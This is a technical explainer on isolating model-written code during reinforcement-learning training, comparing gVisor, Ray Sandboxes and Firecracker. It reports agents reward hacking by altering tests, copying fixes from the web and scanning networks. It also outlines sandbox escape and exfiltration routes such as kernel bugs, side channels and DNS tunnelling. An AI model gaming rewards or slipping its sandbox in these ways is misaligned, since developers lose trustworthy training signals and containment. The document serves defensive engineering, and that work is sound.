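# Isolating AI-written code in reinforcement-learning training on machines nobody fully trusts

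## Why training runs model-written code, and who has to be protected from whom

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the model towards the attempts that score well. RL suits programming unusually well because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests by running it. A developer who trains a coding model this way therefore runs millions of programs that the model has just written and no person has read, many of them on computers the developer doesn't own.

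A program may damage the computer it runs on or access things there that it shouldn't. The computer's owner, who controls everything that happens on it, may also copy the developer's material or send back false results. *Bidirectional isolation* means protecting the computer from the program while also protecting the program and its data from the computer's owner.

### One training step

The *trainer* is the set of machines that holds the model and updates its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. At the start of each step, the trainer sends the current weights to the *workers*, the machines that generate attempts, run code, or both. The model receives a task, such as a function to write or a bug to fix, and produces a *rollout*, one complete attempt including any code it writes and runs. The code runs in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a program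 can read, change, use or contact. A *verifier*, which for code is usually a set of tests, turns the outcome into a single number, the *reward*. Rollouts and rewards go back to the trainer, which computes new weights and starts the next step.

Most openly published models are trained with some variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), according to *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026). The model attempts each task several times, usually 8 or 16. Each attempt, or rollout, receives an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average reward of its group: A_i = r_i − mean(r). Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The model learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all score the same.

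One step of this kind will serve as the example throughout. A developer picks 256 coding tasks and the model makes 16 rollouts of each, which gives 4,096 programs. Each program runs on a rented machine against hidden tests, which the model does not see while it works. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the company Prime Intellect trained with the same numbers of prompts and rollouts, although its prompts mixed code with mathematics, science and other subjects. The coding problems had up to 15 test cases, and more than 4,000 sandboxes ran at the same time. At 15 tests each, the 4,096 programs in the example need 61,440 test runs. Prime Intellect aimed to fit 256 sandboxes on each machine, so the step would fill 16 rented machines. At Prime Intellect's pace of about 1,500 seconds a step, the next 4,096 programs would arrive 25 minutes later.

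Many coding tasks require more than the single program in this example. The model works as an agent that reads a repository, runs commands, edits files and tries again, and each rollout needs its own copy of the software environment throughout. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in Amazon's training runs. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts its changes as a patch, applies the patch in a second sandbox, and runs the tests there. The first sandbox is idle for most of its lifetime (74–91% in the traces the team sampled) while the model generates its next action elsewhere.

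Generating text and executing code may happen on different machines, which matters for security. Generating text requires expensive graphics processors and a copy of the model's weights. Executing code requires ordinary processors, the repository and, at grading time, the tests, but not the weights.

| | Machine that generates text | Machine that executes code |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No |
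| Private repository | Only the parts that the model reads | Yes |
| Hidden tests | No | Yes, if grading happens there |
| Rewards | No | Yes, if grading happens there |

In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe how the Chinese developer DeepSeek keeps trusted GPU servers strictly separate from sandboxes containing untrusted code, with a single gateway as the only network path between them. By contrast, in *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026), the rollout workers run the model, execute its commands and compute the rewards. The trainer runs on cloud servers connected to them by a network tunnel and never executes a command. A dishonest worker in that arrangement would have access to everything in both columns of the table.

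### What a sandbox is made of

The *kernel* is the core of an operating system, the one program with full control over the processor, memory, disks and network. Ordinary programs cannot access these directly. To open a file or a connection, a program makes a *system call*, a request that the kernel carries out or refuses. Most of the harm a program can do outside its own memory goes through system calls, so much of a sandbox's work is controlling them. *Securely extending and running low-code applications with C#* (2023) says that a sandbox intercepts system calls to try to reduce the damage from malicious code, but does not stop that code from executing.

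A *container* is a group of processes to which the kernel shows a private view of files, network and other processes, usually with a cap on memory and processor time. Containers start fast and add little overhead, but all containers on a machine share its kernel, so a bug in that kernel weakens the isolation of every one. A *virtual machine* (VM) imitates a whole computer and boots its own kernel. A program that crashes or takes over that inner kernel must still get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the VM with help from the processor.

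MicroVMs, which are small virtual machines with very few emulated devices, isolate code more strongly than containers, but fewer fit on a machine. A single DeepSeek machine holds up to 3,200 containers or up to 800 microVMs. Another compromise is gVisor, a kernel written as an ordinary program, which handles most of a container's system calls in place of the host's kernel.

Running code in a container guarantees little isolation by itself. UT Austin's lecture slides, *OS isolation*, show the same tool launching one container with access to the host's entire file system and another with no network, a read-only copy of one folder and a fixed amount of memory. Amazon's sandboxes fall somewhere in between. Yan and colleagues run model-written code with administrator rights inside containers, with no filter on system calls, and say they do not claim to protect against a malicious neighbour on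 the same machine.

### What the code can do to the worker

A *threat model* describes who might do harm, how, and to what. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training groups of agents on collective rewards, starts its threat model by assuming that the AI model will use any capability its environment exposes.

Isolation matters even for a program that only has to sort a list, for two reasons. First, a model in training writes a lot of bad code, which can do harm by accident. Second, RL strengthens whatever scores well, and a program that alters its tests so that they pass scores as well as a correct one. If one rollout in sixteen stumbles on this trick, the next update makes it more common, without anyone having planned it. This is usually called *reward hacking*, and it means that programs may exploit a sandbox's weak points more often as training goes on.

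The UT Austin slides compare the situation to grading homework, where a stranger's program runs with the teacher's privileges. The program can read the teacher's access keys, rewrite the tests, starve other grading jobs of resources, or leave a process running after the session ends. The same risks apply to an RL worker, and reports from production include examples.

Credentials are probably the most valuable thing model-written code can reach. Some may be keys stored in files, but a cloud machine usually also has a metadata service, a fixed network address where software on the machine can fetch temporary credentials. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a study of training agents on long software tasks, every sandbox tries to connect to that service at start-up, and the rollout fails immediately if it gets a response. *Arctic-SWE* also warns against enforcing network limits through settings inside the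 sandbox, because the model can see and unset them.

An agent with network access can also look up the answer instead of working it out. *Arctic-SWE* cites an audit of 731 agent trajectories in which a model-based judge attributed 57% of the reward hacks to copying the real fix from the public web. DeepSeek's agents scanned ports and services for reachable code mirrors, and they fetched newer releases of software packages to look for the function they were supposed to write. Such scans spoil the training data, and the people whose systems were scanned may complain to the owner of the machine running the agent.

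Other rollouts are at risk too. During a live check at Amazon, an unrelated container on the cluster ran commands inside sandboxes where the team had blocked outgoing traffic but not incoming traffic. Yan and colleagues note that if one of these had been a grading sandbox, the intruder could have changed its files and its reward. They now require a separate access token for each sandbox. GRPO also creates an incentive for interference, because advantage is relative and a program that broke its fifteen siblings would, in principle, raise its own.

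Model-written code can also threaten availability without being hostile. One DeepSeek agent ran a text search over the entire file system. The search read a special file that the kernel generates, which triggered a kernel bug and crashed the kernel. On a machine where 256 sandboxes share one kernel, a single such search could end 256 rollouts. Another agent started a command that prints the same line forever, and the platform recorded tens of gigabytes of output. Chen and colleagues mention a sandbox that ran out of memory because a program created a million files.

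### What the worker can do to the developer

In the second threat model, the untrusted party is whoever controls the worker, whether its owner, an administrator, or an intruder who has taken it over. The two models overlap in the last case, because a program that breaks out of its sandbox and takes over the machine gains most of the powers of a dishonest owner.

Some of the harm is theft of model weights, code or tests. A worker that generates text must hold the weights in usable form, and weights are the most expensive thing a developer has. A worker that executes code holds the repositories, which may be private, and the hidden tests. Hidden tests need protection because they lose their value once the model can see them; *Train What You Deploy* (2026) treats any verifier that an agent can observe as an opening for reward hacking. For this reason, the environment in *Avalon-M1* keeps hidden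 tests out of the sandbox until grading. This protects the tests from the model's program but does little against the machine's owner, who can wait until grading starts and copy them then.

The rest of the harm is falsification, and the most common motive may be saving money rather than sabotage. *SVIP* (2024), a study of paid inference services, describes a provider who saves money by secretly running a much smaller model than the one the customer ordered. *TOPLOC* (2025) presents a method for detecting such substitutions and also tests it against altered prompts and reduced numerical precision. An RL worker could likewise substitute a smaller model, and the trainer would then learn from text that its own model never produced. A saboteur has subtler options, because a solution can pass every test and still carry unwanted content, as *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) demonstrated.

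A false reward is even simpler to produce. Suppose all 16 programs for one task in the example fail. Every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the task has no effect on the update. If the worker falsely reports that one of them passed, the group average becomes 1/16, that program receives an advantage of +0.94, and the other fifteen receive −0.06 each. The update then pushes the model towards that wrong program. In the version of GRPO that Blagoev and colleagues set out, the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which raises the false pass's advantage to nearly +4.

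A worker can distort training even without lying directly about any program. When a sandbox failed in the INTELLECT-3 run, the system left that completion out of the update. This is sensible, since a hardware fault is not evidence of a program's quality, but it would also allow a worker to choose which completions count by letting selected sandboxes fail.

Cheating is hard to detect because honest workers can also produce different results. Amazon's team ran 500 reference patches, the known good solutions to a standard set of tasks, under different conditions. Fifteen received different verdicts, eleven of them when the sandbox had no outgoing network access. If a developer reruns a sample of programs and a few per cent of the results don't match, that alone doesn't prove a worker cheated.

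### Three kinds of worker

How much of the second threat model applies depends on whose machine it is.

When a developer uses its own machines, it is both their owner and the potential victim, and the main danger is the code. DeepSeek's precautions address this case. Some of the second threat model still applies, since employees can abuse their access and intruders can gain it. The cluster may also be shared. Amazon's sandboxes run on a cluster with other workloads, and Yan and colleagues treat both those workloads and the model's code as untrusted.

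A cloud provider is an identifiable company that the developer has a contract with and can sue. It also has a reputation to lose, and *SVIP* relies on that incentive when it assumes that platforms will want to police their suppliers. These risks deter systematic fraud, but I expect them to do less against a single curious administrator or a break-in that the provider hasn't noticed. The provider's staff still run the hypervisor, which can read the customer's memory in an ordinary virtual machine.

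An anonymous contributor offers none of these assurances. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), an earlier Prime Intellect project, trusted central machines computed the updates while untrusted machines generated the rollouts. Blagoev and colleagues study a looser arrangement in which every node also trains its own model, so every node, honest or not, holds the prompts, the unit tests and the reward function. The developer can hide nothing from participants and can only check what they send back.

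An *untrusted worker* is a machine whose owner or administrator might read, alter or fake what runs on it. The contributor's machine is always untrusted in this sense, and so is the rented machine in the example if the developer wants a guarantee that does not depend on the provider behaving well.

### Why an ordinary sandbox protects only one side

If each of the sixteen rented machines had a sandbox that no program could escape, the sandboxes would keep the worker safe but give the developer almost no protection against the owner.

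A sandbox does not protect a program from the host, because the host's own software builds the sandbox. To start the program, the host loads its instructions and data into memory that the host controls. Whoever controls that software can read the memory, pause the program, swap a file, or ignore the outcome and report a different one. Encrypting the tests on disk and on the network protects them only until they run, because an ordinary processor needs them in readable form. *Isolating Functions at the Hardware Limit with Virtines* (2021), which puts single functions into tiny virtual machines, lists typical objectives for such a design, all of which restrict the guest rather than the host: the guest must not modify the host, disturb another guest, or reach data outside its permissions.

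The *trusted computing base* of a security claim is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold. If a program runs in a container, the claim "this program cannot read the worker's files" depends on the processor, the host's kernel and the software that sets up the container. The worker's owner has good reason to keep these working correctly. The claim "the worker's owner cannot read the hidden tests" has the same trusted computing base, but the owner controls it, so the claim holds only if the owner acts honestly.

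Confidential VMs, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host's software can't read it, address that second claim. But the standard kind assumes that everything inside the VM is mutually trusted, as Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*. That is a poor assumption about 4,096 unread programs. Defending against the agent and the host separately is also not always enough. *Airlock* (2026) also addresses collusion, in which a misbehaving agent and a misbehaving host pass information to each other through ordinary disk and network requests, by removing the host from that path.

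No single control covers all of this, so engineers use *defence in depth*, which means placing several controls on the same risk so that one failure does not defeat them all. The Amazon team's software let users label a sandbox as having no outgoing network access, but in a live check all six sandboxes with that label reached the internet, because only a patched version of the software installed the rule that blocks access. The system now rejects the label unless it also installs the rule, and a separate probe tests the connection before grading.

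Such layers help only if one can fail without the others failing too. The host's kernel enforces both a container's private view of the file system and the filter on its system calls, so one bug in that kernel may remove both defences.

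## Ray Sandboxes: a user-space kernel between the code and the worker

Many sandboxes for model-written code rely on the worker's kernel to confine it. gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the program and the worker's kernel. Ray Sandboxes, an experimental library from August 2026, runs gVisor on the clusters that already coordinate RL training. A careful sandbox without a second kernel is a useful baseline for judging how much gVisor adds.

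### Judge, a sandbox that relies on the host's kernel

*Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 27,965 programming-contest problems for RL, with an average of 86 tests each. The team at the Chinese company Kuaishou also wrote a sandbox named Judge to run those tests.

Before a program starts, Judge drops its administrator rights and switches to an ordinary user account. If the switch fails, Judge aborts the run. It places the program in a private network with no route out and makes the file system read-only except for the working directory. Limits on processor time and memory stop runaway programs, and no file may exceed 64 MB.

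While the program runs, Judge supervises its system calls through ptrace, a Linux debugging facility that lets one process pause another at each system call. Judge checks each call against a list of permitted ones and kills the program if the call isn't listed. C and C++ programs may use 78 calls, while Python programs may use 312 because the interpreter itself needs many of them.

Fu and colleagues compared Judge with Firejail, a widely used Linux sandbox, on 8,234 contest problems with Python solutions. Under Judge, 7,058 solutions passed in 902 seconds, compared with 6,851 in 1,006 seconds under Firejail. In a larger test with 100 test cases per problem, Judge took 15,514 seconds, 44.6% less than Firejail's 28,014, and 1.4% more solutions passed.

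If both sandboxes ran the same solutions, the sandboxes caused the difference of 207 passes, and a trainer using Firejail would have given some correct programs a reward of 0. The tests measured speed and compatibility, and Fu and colleagues do not report trying to break out of either sandbox. Their own RL experiments used Firejail because they lacked the resources to try Judge in training.

Judge's weakness is that the host's kernel still carries out every permitted call. The Python list permits 312 calls, most of what Linux offers, so a Python program can reach most of the kernel's code, including any bugs in it. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the example of Dirty COW, a Linux bug that let several threads racing each other gain control of memory belonging to the system. One way to trigger it began with opening a file, which a sandbox can hardly forbid. Once a program controls the kernel,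 Judge's other protections fail too, because the same kernel enforces them.

According to the same document, supervising calls through ptrace has another problem. After the supervisor checks a call, another thread may change the call's arguments before the kernel executes it. This matters when the supervisor bases its decision on arguments held in the program's memory, such as a file name. It matters much less if the supervisor checks only which call the program is making, which may be all that Judge does.

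### How gVisor handles a system call

gVisor's central component is the *Sentry*, a reimplementation of much of Linux in the programming language Go. It has its own memory management, file systems, network stack and process table. The sandboxed program treats the Sentry as its kernel, while the host treats it as one more ordinary process.

The Sentry never passes a program's system call through to the host, and it handles some calls without using the host. For example, it returns a program's process number from its own table, and it generates a fake log when a program requests the kernel's log. gVisor's introduction for security researchers shows a sample of this log that includes the line "Committing treasure map to memory".

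gVisor normally catches system calls with a method called Systrap. Most software uses the Linux feature *seccomp* to refuse system calls, but Systrap uses it to divert them to the Sentry. Systrap needs no virtualisation hardware, so gVisor can run inside an ordinary rented virtual machine. gVisor can instead use the processor's virtualisation features, but this is generally slower when the host is itself a virtual machine.

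Suppose one of the 4,096 programs in the example opens a file of test inputs and reads it. In gVisor's original design, the Sentry receives the call to open the file but has no permission to open files on the host, so it sends a request to the *Gofer*, a slightly more privileged companion process that manages the container's files. The Gofer opens the file and returns a *file descriptor*, a handle to an open file. The Sentry uses that handle to make its own read call to the host, then gives the data to the program. The program has therefore caused a host system call without choosing its arguments.

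Asking the Gofer about every file operation is slow, so gVisor added a feature called directfs, now on by default, that lets the sandbox process access the container's files directly. The Gofer still supplies the handles to the container's file system, and the sandbox cannot get outside it through a parent directory or a malicious link. As gVisor (2023) acknowledges, this relies less on filtering system calls and more on Linux's own file-system isolation. gVisor's *Rootfs Overlay* (2023) describes another optimization, which keeps a program's changes to the container's root file system in a layer inside the sandbox and stores them in a hidden file on the host.

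When a program opens a network connection, the Sentry's own network stack creates the socket, which is the program's end of the connection, and builds the packets. It writes them to a virtual network device, and the host forwards or drops them. The host's kernel opens no socket for the program, except in gVisor's host networking mode, where the Sentry opens sockets there. gVisor (2020) warns that networking support could significantly weaken the security model, and host networking gives up part of the separation that the Sentry's own stack provides.

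A second seccomp filter restricts the Sentry itself. In the standard configuration, the Sentry can't start new programs or open network connections on the host. It can use the handles it already has, set timers, manage signals and coordinate its threads. It also runs with very few privileges and an isolated view of the file system. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) points out that these restrictions still apply if a program takes over the Sentry.

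An attacker therefore needs a flaw in the Sentry and then another in the host's kernel that can be reached through the few calls the filter allows. The two kernels share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to exist in both. Judge has no comparable second barrier. A virtual machine has one, but takes longer to start and usually reserves memory in advance.

The separation also helps with accidents. Under gVisor, the text search that crashed a kernel at DeepSeek would have read a special file generated by the Sentry, so it would not have reached the bug in the host.

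### Sandboxes inside a Ray cluster

Ray is an open-source system for running a Python program across many machines. Several RL frameworks, including veRL and SkyRL, use it to coordinate trainers and rollout workers. Teams that needed sandboxes usually paid for a hosted service or ran a separate system next to their Ray cluster. *Announcing Native Sandboxing in Ray* (Moritz, Kim and Zhang, 2026) presented a library that makes sandboxes part of the cluster. The company Anyscale published the announcement, and Google was a partner in the work.

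Ray represents each sandbox as an *actor*, a long-lived process that other parts of the program can call. The training code requests a sandbox with, say, one processor core, 512 MB of memory and a particular container image (a packaged set of files and software). Ray's scheduler finds a machine with enough free capacity and reserves the requested amount. The actor starts gVisor there, forwards commands and files to the sandbox, and returns the output. If the Ray worker that created a sandbox crashes, Ray stops the sandbox so that abandoned rollouts do not keep using memory.

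By default, the root file system is read-only, only the working directory is writable, and there is no network. A developer can cap a sandbox's disk use, and once the sandbox reaches the cap, further writes fail but the program keeps running. If a program exceeds its memory limit, the sandbox ends but the Ray worker hosting it keeps running. Ray won't create a sandbox with a processor or memory limit on a machine that isn't set up to enforce that limit.

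Ray's documentation, which still labels the library as alpha software, describes four network settings:

| Setting | What the program can reach | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| none (default) | Nothing outside the sandbox | Untrusted code that needs no network |
| public | The public internet, or only the addresses on a list | Code that needs packages or outside services |
| host | Everything the machine can reach, including internal services | Trusted code only |
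| sandbox | Whatever gVisor's own network stack can reach, without filtering by Ray | Trusted code only |

In the public setting, Ray gives the sandbox a private network and installs firewall rules that drop all outgoing traffic except name lookups and traffic to permitted addresses. Every public internet address is permitted unless the developer supplies a list. The rules always block the usual addresses of cloud metadata services. If the rules fail to install, the sandbox doesn't start, which avoids the failure at Amazon where sandboxes labelled offline could reach the internet. Developers can change the list during a run, for instance to let a sandbox install packages and then block all traffic except name lookups.

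To make this work, Ray runs gVisor in its host networking mode inside the private network. Every packet then passes through firewall rules that the program can't change, even as an administrator inside the sandbox, because the Sentry doesn't pass on requests to change them. However, this mode gives the program more contact with the host's kernel, since its connections use real kernel sockets. gVisor's production guide suggests the host's network stack for semi-trusted applications that put network speed first, but model-written code hardly qualifies as semi-trusted. The default setting is therefore safer than the public one, because the program has nowhere to send data and can't exercise the host's code for outside connections.

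In the announcement, Moritz and colleagues report starting 100,000 sandboxes in 20 seconds across thousands of machines on Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's service for renting clusters. They do not say how large the machines were, whether the container images were already on them, or whether the sandboxes did any work after starting.

The rate comes to 5,000 sandboxes a second, which is good evidence that Ray's scheduler can place sandboxes quickly across a very large cluster. It is little evidence of how many fit on one machine, because the test used at least 2,000 machines and placed no more than 50 sandboxes on each, on average. The example puts 256 on each of sixteen machines, so the test doesn't show that all 4,096 could be placed in less than a second.

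### Google's alternative: separate machines and a warm pool

Ray Sandboxes can run on the same machines as Ray's other workers. Google's tutorial *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard* instead puts gVisor sandboxes on dedicated machines, separate from those where Ray runs the training loop and generates the rollouts.

The tutorial uses this design mainly for speed. Kubernetes, the software that manages the cluster, has to schedule and start each new container, and hundreds of rollouts requesting containers at once would overload it. GKE therefore keeps a pool of sandboxes running, with the code repository and its dependencies already installed. When a rollout needs a sandbox, a Ray worker sends a web request to a router, which assigns one from the pool. Google says obtaining a sandbox takes under 200 milliseconds. The worker then sends it the program, collects the result and deletes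 the sandbox.

Separation also limits what an escaped program could reach. In the tutorial, the model runs on a machine with a graphics processor and the sandboxes run elsewhere, so a program that escaped gVisor would reach a machine without the model's weights. With Ray Sandboxes, it might reach a machine that also generates rollouts, along with Ray's network ports. Ray's documentation advises operators to require a token on those ports. Agent Sandbox, the Kubernetes project whose software the tutorial uses, uses the term "proxy execution" for the tutorial's arrangement, in which the Ray process that handles a rollout stays in the trusted cluster and the untrusted code runs outside it.

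Ray users can now also run training and sandboxes on separate clusters, using an experimental web interface described in the documentation. Moritz and colleagues had listed such an interface among their plans, partly to allow this separation.

The tutorial is a demonstration, and some of its settings would be unsafe in production. Its router accepts requests without authentication. Its network policy blocks the metadata service but permits every other address, so it wouldn't stop a sandboxed program from contacting the router. The reward is also crude, because any script that finishes without an error earns 1.0, whether or not it fixed the bug. A script that does nothing would get full marks, and the model would learn the wrong thing even if gVisor contained that script perfectly.

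### Tencent's test of 74,379 cases

A reimplementation of Linux will differ from Linux in places, and in RL those differences produce wrong rewards. Suppose a model writes sixteen correct programs, and four of them use a system call that the Sentry lacks. Those four fail, and the update trains the model to avoid a valid way of solving the problem.

*Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) measured how often this happens. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for RL training. Its engineers chose gVisor over microVMs partly because gVisor runs inside ordinary virtual machines, while the microVM systems they considered needed whole physical machines. They then ran 74,379 cases from ten datasets, once in an ordinary container and once in gVisor, and compared the pass rates.

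| Dataset | Cases | Ordinary container | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 100.00% | 99.60% | 100.00% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
| All ten datasets | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

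Before the fixes, gVisor's overall pass rate was 1.6 percentage points lower. The losses were concentrated in a few software projects, and a single fix sometimes repaired hundreds of cases. On Multi-SWE-RL the gap was more than seven points. Both pass rates on that dataset are low because Tencent was still adapting its test system to it.

One project's tests failed because gVisor lacked a call for copying part of a file and did not notify programs when another program emptied a file they were watching. Other software failed because it looked for system information files that gVisor didn't provide. Tencent had AI coding agents read the logs and source code of thousands of differing cases and propose causes, which engineers then reviewed. More than ten of the resulting fixes are now part of gVisor.

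Many failures that appeared under gVisor had other causes. A build of the Android version of Thunderbird, an email program, often failed under gVisor because one part of the build deleted a folder while another was still writing to it. The same build failed five times out of seven in an ordinary container. gVisor's slower system calls made this fault more likely to show. Tan and colleagues therefore always run a failing case in an ordinary container before attributing the failure to gVisor, which is sensible because about 13% of all cases fail there too.

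The final overall pass rate is slightly higher under gVisor than in an ordinary container. gVisor can't match Linux better than Linux itself does, so differences of this size must come from unreliable tests or other noise. Similar totals can also hide disagreements in both directions on individual cases, and training uses the individual verdicts. Still, such a small gap across so many projects is strong evidence that gVisor no longer distorts rewards much on this kind of work. The article appeared on gVisor's own site, but it gives results for each dataset, including those where gVisor still does worse.

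### What the second kernel costs

gVisor's overhead depends on how often a program asks its kernel for something. Code that mostly calculates runs on the processor directly, and gVisor's *Performance Guide* describes the overhead for such work as minimal. At the Chinese company Ant, 70% of applications under gVisor had an overhead below 1%, and another 25% had one below 3%, as gVisor (2021) reports. Ant's engineers had worked to remove bottlenecks first, and business applications that run for a long time are a kinder test than thousands of short scripts.

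Programs that open many small files slow down more. Google Cloud's examples are Python programs with many imports and large projects built from source. Coding rollouts constantly involve both. In the example, each of the 61,440 test runs may start a new Python interpreter, which loads its libraries from disk before running any tests. Networking is typically the second most affected area, according to gVisor's production guide, because gVisor's network stack is designed to favor security over speed.

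Starting a sandbox is quick by comparison, taking tens of milliseconds according to Ray's documentation. Moritz and colleagues also ran whole agent tasks on one virtual machine with 14 processor cores. One task by itself took 29 seconds. When they ran eight tasks, four at a time, the median rose to 45 seconds and the batch took just over three minutes. They didn't run the same tasks in ordinary containers, so these times don't show how much of the delay came from gVisor.

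A bug in gVisor can add far more overhead than its design does. Tencent traced unusually high processor use on its evaluation cluster to tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open for agents. gVisor was returning slightly wrong information from a system call that waits for events, which made tmux check again in an endless loop. tmux used 96.6% of a processor core in each container, compared with almost none under ordinary Linux. With 256 such containers on a machine, idle terminals would have needed about 247 cores. Fixing the bug reduced tmux's idle processor use to zero.

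For RL, the published evidence is much better on correctness than on speed. Tan and colleagues compare pass rates for tens of thousands of cases but not running times, so a developer choosing gVisor would have to measure the slowdown on their own tasks.

### What gVisor leaves open

The Sentry may contain exploitable flaws. To reduce this risk, gVisor's developers write it in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors common in C. They also confine unsafe code to marked files and continuously test the Sentry with unusual inputs to find bugs. But it is still a large program that imitates an even larger one, and each compatibility fix of the kind Tencent needed adds code that hostile programs can reach. A program that took over the Sentry would control everything in its own sandbox and could begin looking for a flaw in the host. An attacker could also bypass the Sentry if a bug in the software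 that starts containers caused one to start without gVisor.

gVisor does not protect against hardware side channels, which are leaks through the physical behaviour of a processor. For example, the time it takes to read a piece of memory can depend on what another program has just done. Spectre is the best-known family of these leaks. gVisor intercepts system calls and certain memory events but otherwise lets the program use the processor freely, so it relies on the host's kernel and firmware to protect against side channels. gVisor's *Resource Model* also notes that several sandboxes may share the same host memory for files, and that this sharing does not rule out side channels. On a machine with 256 sandboxes, a program might obtain data from many other sandboxes, including the hidden tests for other tasks.

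gVisor also does not prevent code from misusing network access that the developer permits. Under Ray's public setting, code can send data to any permitted address. Even if the list of permitted addresses is empty, code can still look up domain names, and it can send data out by hiding it in those names, because public name servers forward queries for any domain. Ray's documentation recommends disabling network access entirely when no data may leave the sandbox. If a sandbox can contact a package server or another internal service, a flaw in that service may let code escape without going through the Sentry.

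All of these gaps concern harm from the program. gVisor protects against the worker's owner no better than any other ordinary sandbox, since an administrator can read the Sentry's memory and change its results. Ray also uses the machine's own disk to store container images and the files that sandboxes write. gVisor's monitoring feature, which is useful for detecting intruders, can also show a curious owner what a sandboxed program is doing.

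The owner could even run the programs in ordinary containers while claiming to use gVisor. Tencent's results suggest that the developer would struggle to notice, since pass rates are now almost the same in both.

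## Firecracker: a separate small virtual machine for each program

gVisor gives each sandbox a kernel written as an ordinary program. Firecracker gives it a real Linux kernel in a small virtual machine and relies on the processor to keep that kernel away from the host. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs side by side on shared machines. AWS released it as open-source software in November 2018, and DeepSeek now uses it in RL training.

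### How a processor runs two kernels

A kernel normally has full control of the processor. Modern processors have a guest mode, in which a second kernel can run programs and manage memory without controlling the machine. The processor translates every memory address the guest uses through a table that the host controls, so the guest cannot refer to memory outside its share.

When the guest needs something from the host, such as data from a disk, the processor suspends the guest and returns control to the host, which is called a *VM exit*. On Linux, two pieces of software handle these exits. KVM, a part of the host's kernel, moves the processor in and out of guest mode. A *virtual machine monitor*, an ordinary program, imitates the disk, network card and other devices that the guest uses.

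Most of what a program does causes no exit, because its calculations run directly on the processor and its system calls go to the guest kernel. The program can therefore use all of Linux, including the rarely used parts that a filter like Judge's tries to block. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) treats the guest kernel as untrusted, so a program that takes over that kernel still faces another barrier.

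### A monitor with most of the parts removed

In 2020 the usual monitor, QEMU, had more than 1.4 million lines of code, imitated over 40 devices and could need up to 270 different system calls. A flaw in the code for any of those devices might let a guest take over the monitor. Agache and colleagues kept KVM but replaced QEMU with Firecracker, about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Firecracker gave the guest a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. It had no BIOS, the software that starts an ordinary PC, and could not run Windows.

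For security, Firecracker also limits the guest's storage to a block device, which is a numbered series of fixed-size blocks. The guest kernel organises these into files itself, so a malicious file name or link never reaches the host's file system. Some other monitors share a folder with the guest, which exposes the host's file-system code to the guest's requests.

Each microVM has its own Firecracker process. Before the guest boots, a program called the *jailer* confines that process to a folder that contains little besides Firecracker and the microVM's own files. The jailer also gives the process a private view of the network and of other processes, drops its privileges, and installs a seccomp filter. In 2020 this filter allowed 24 system calls, with checks on their arguments, and 30 device-control requests, most of them for KVM. By comparison, Judge lets a Python program make 312 different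 calls to the host's kernel.

A guest in a Firecracker microVM can still make the host's kernel do work. KVM is part of that kernel and adds about 120,000 lines to it, and Firecracker leaves disk access, networking and scheduling to the host's Linux. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, therefore goes a little too far in arguing that a microVM puts the host's kernel out of reach because an attacker would have to escape the monitor first. Agache and colleagues accept the larger trusted computing base because KVM and these parts of Linux have a long record in heavy use. They also cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, and a guest mostly reaches the host's kernel through common operations.

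### One program, from snapshot to deletion

Booting Linux and loading Python separately for each of the 4,096 programs in the example would repeat a lot of work. A *snapshot* avoids this. The developer boots one microVM, installs the repository, starts Python, and saves the memory, processor registers and device state, along with the disk. Sixteen programs attempt each task, so one snapshot per task could supply sixteen microVMs.

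When a program arrives, the worker starts a new Firecracker process under the jailer and loads the snapshot. The guest resumes from where the snapshot was taken, with Python already running. It writes to its own copy of the disk, so the saved disk stays unchanged. A small helper inside the guest receives and runs the program.

Suppose this program opens a file of test inputs, as in the gVisor example. The guest kernel finds the file in its own file system. If the contents aren't yet in the guest's memory, the guest kernel requests the blocks it needs from the virtual disk. The processor exits to the host, and the Firecracker process reads those blocks from the disk image and returns them. The host receives only block numbers, whereas under gVisor it had to open the file itself.

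A program that crashes the guest kernel ends only its own rollout. Kernel crashes can happen by accident. Huang and colleagues report that on one DeepSeek task, an agent was supposed to send attack commands to a separate target machine, but the commands ran inside the agent's own container and crashed its kernel.

When the tests finish, the worker copies out the result, shuts down the microVM by killing its Firecracker process, and deletes the writable disk.

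Deleting a sandbox is simpler than cleaning it for reuse. Amazon's sandbox service can reuse a grading container up to eight times, but Yan and colleagues note that resetting the code repository does not restore the whole environment. Their software records the installed packages, home directories, running processes and other state beforehand, then restores them or deletes the container. The software can miss changes to anything it didn't record. A microVM restored from a clean snapshot keeps none of the previous program's changes.

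Lambda reuses a microVM for up to 12 hours, but only for the same customer's function. In RL, the next program may be a competing attempt at the same task, so it is safer to use a fresh microVM for each program.

### Why copies need new secrets

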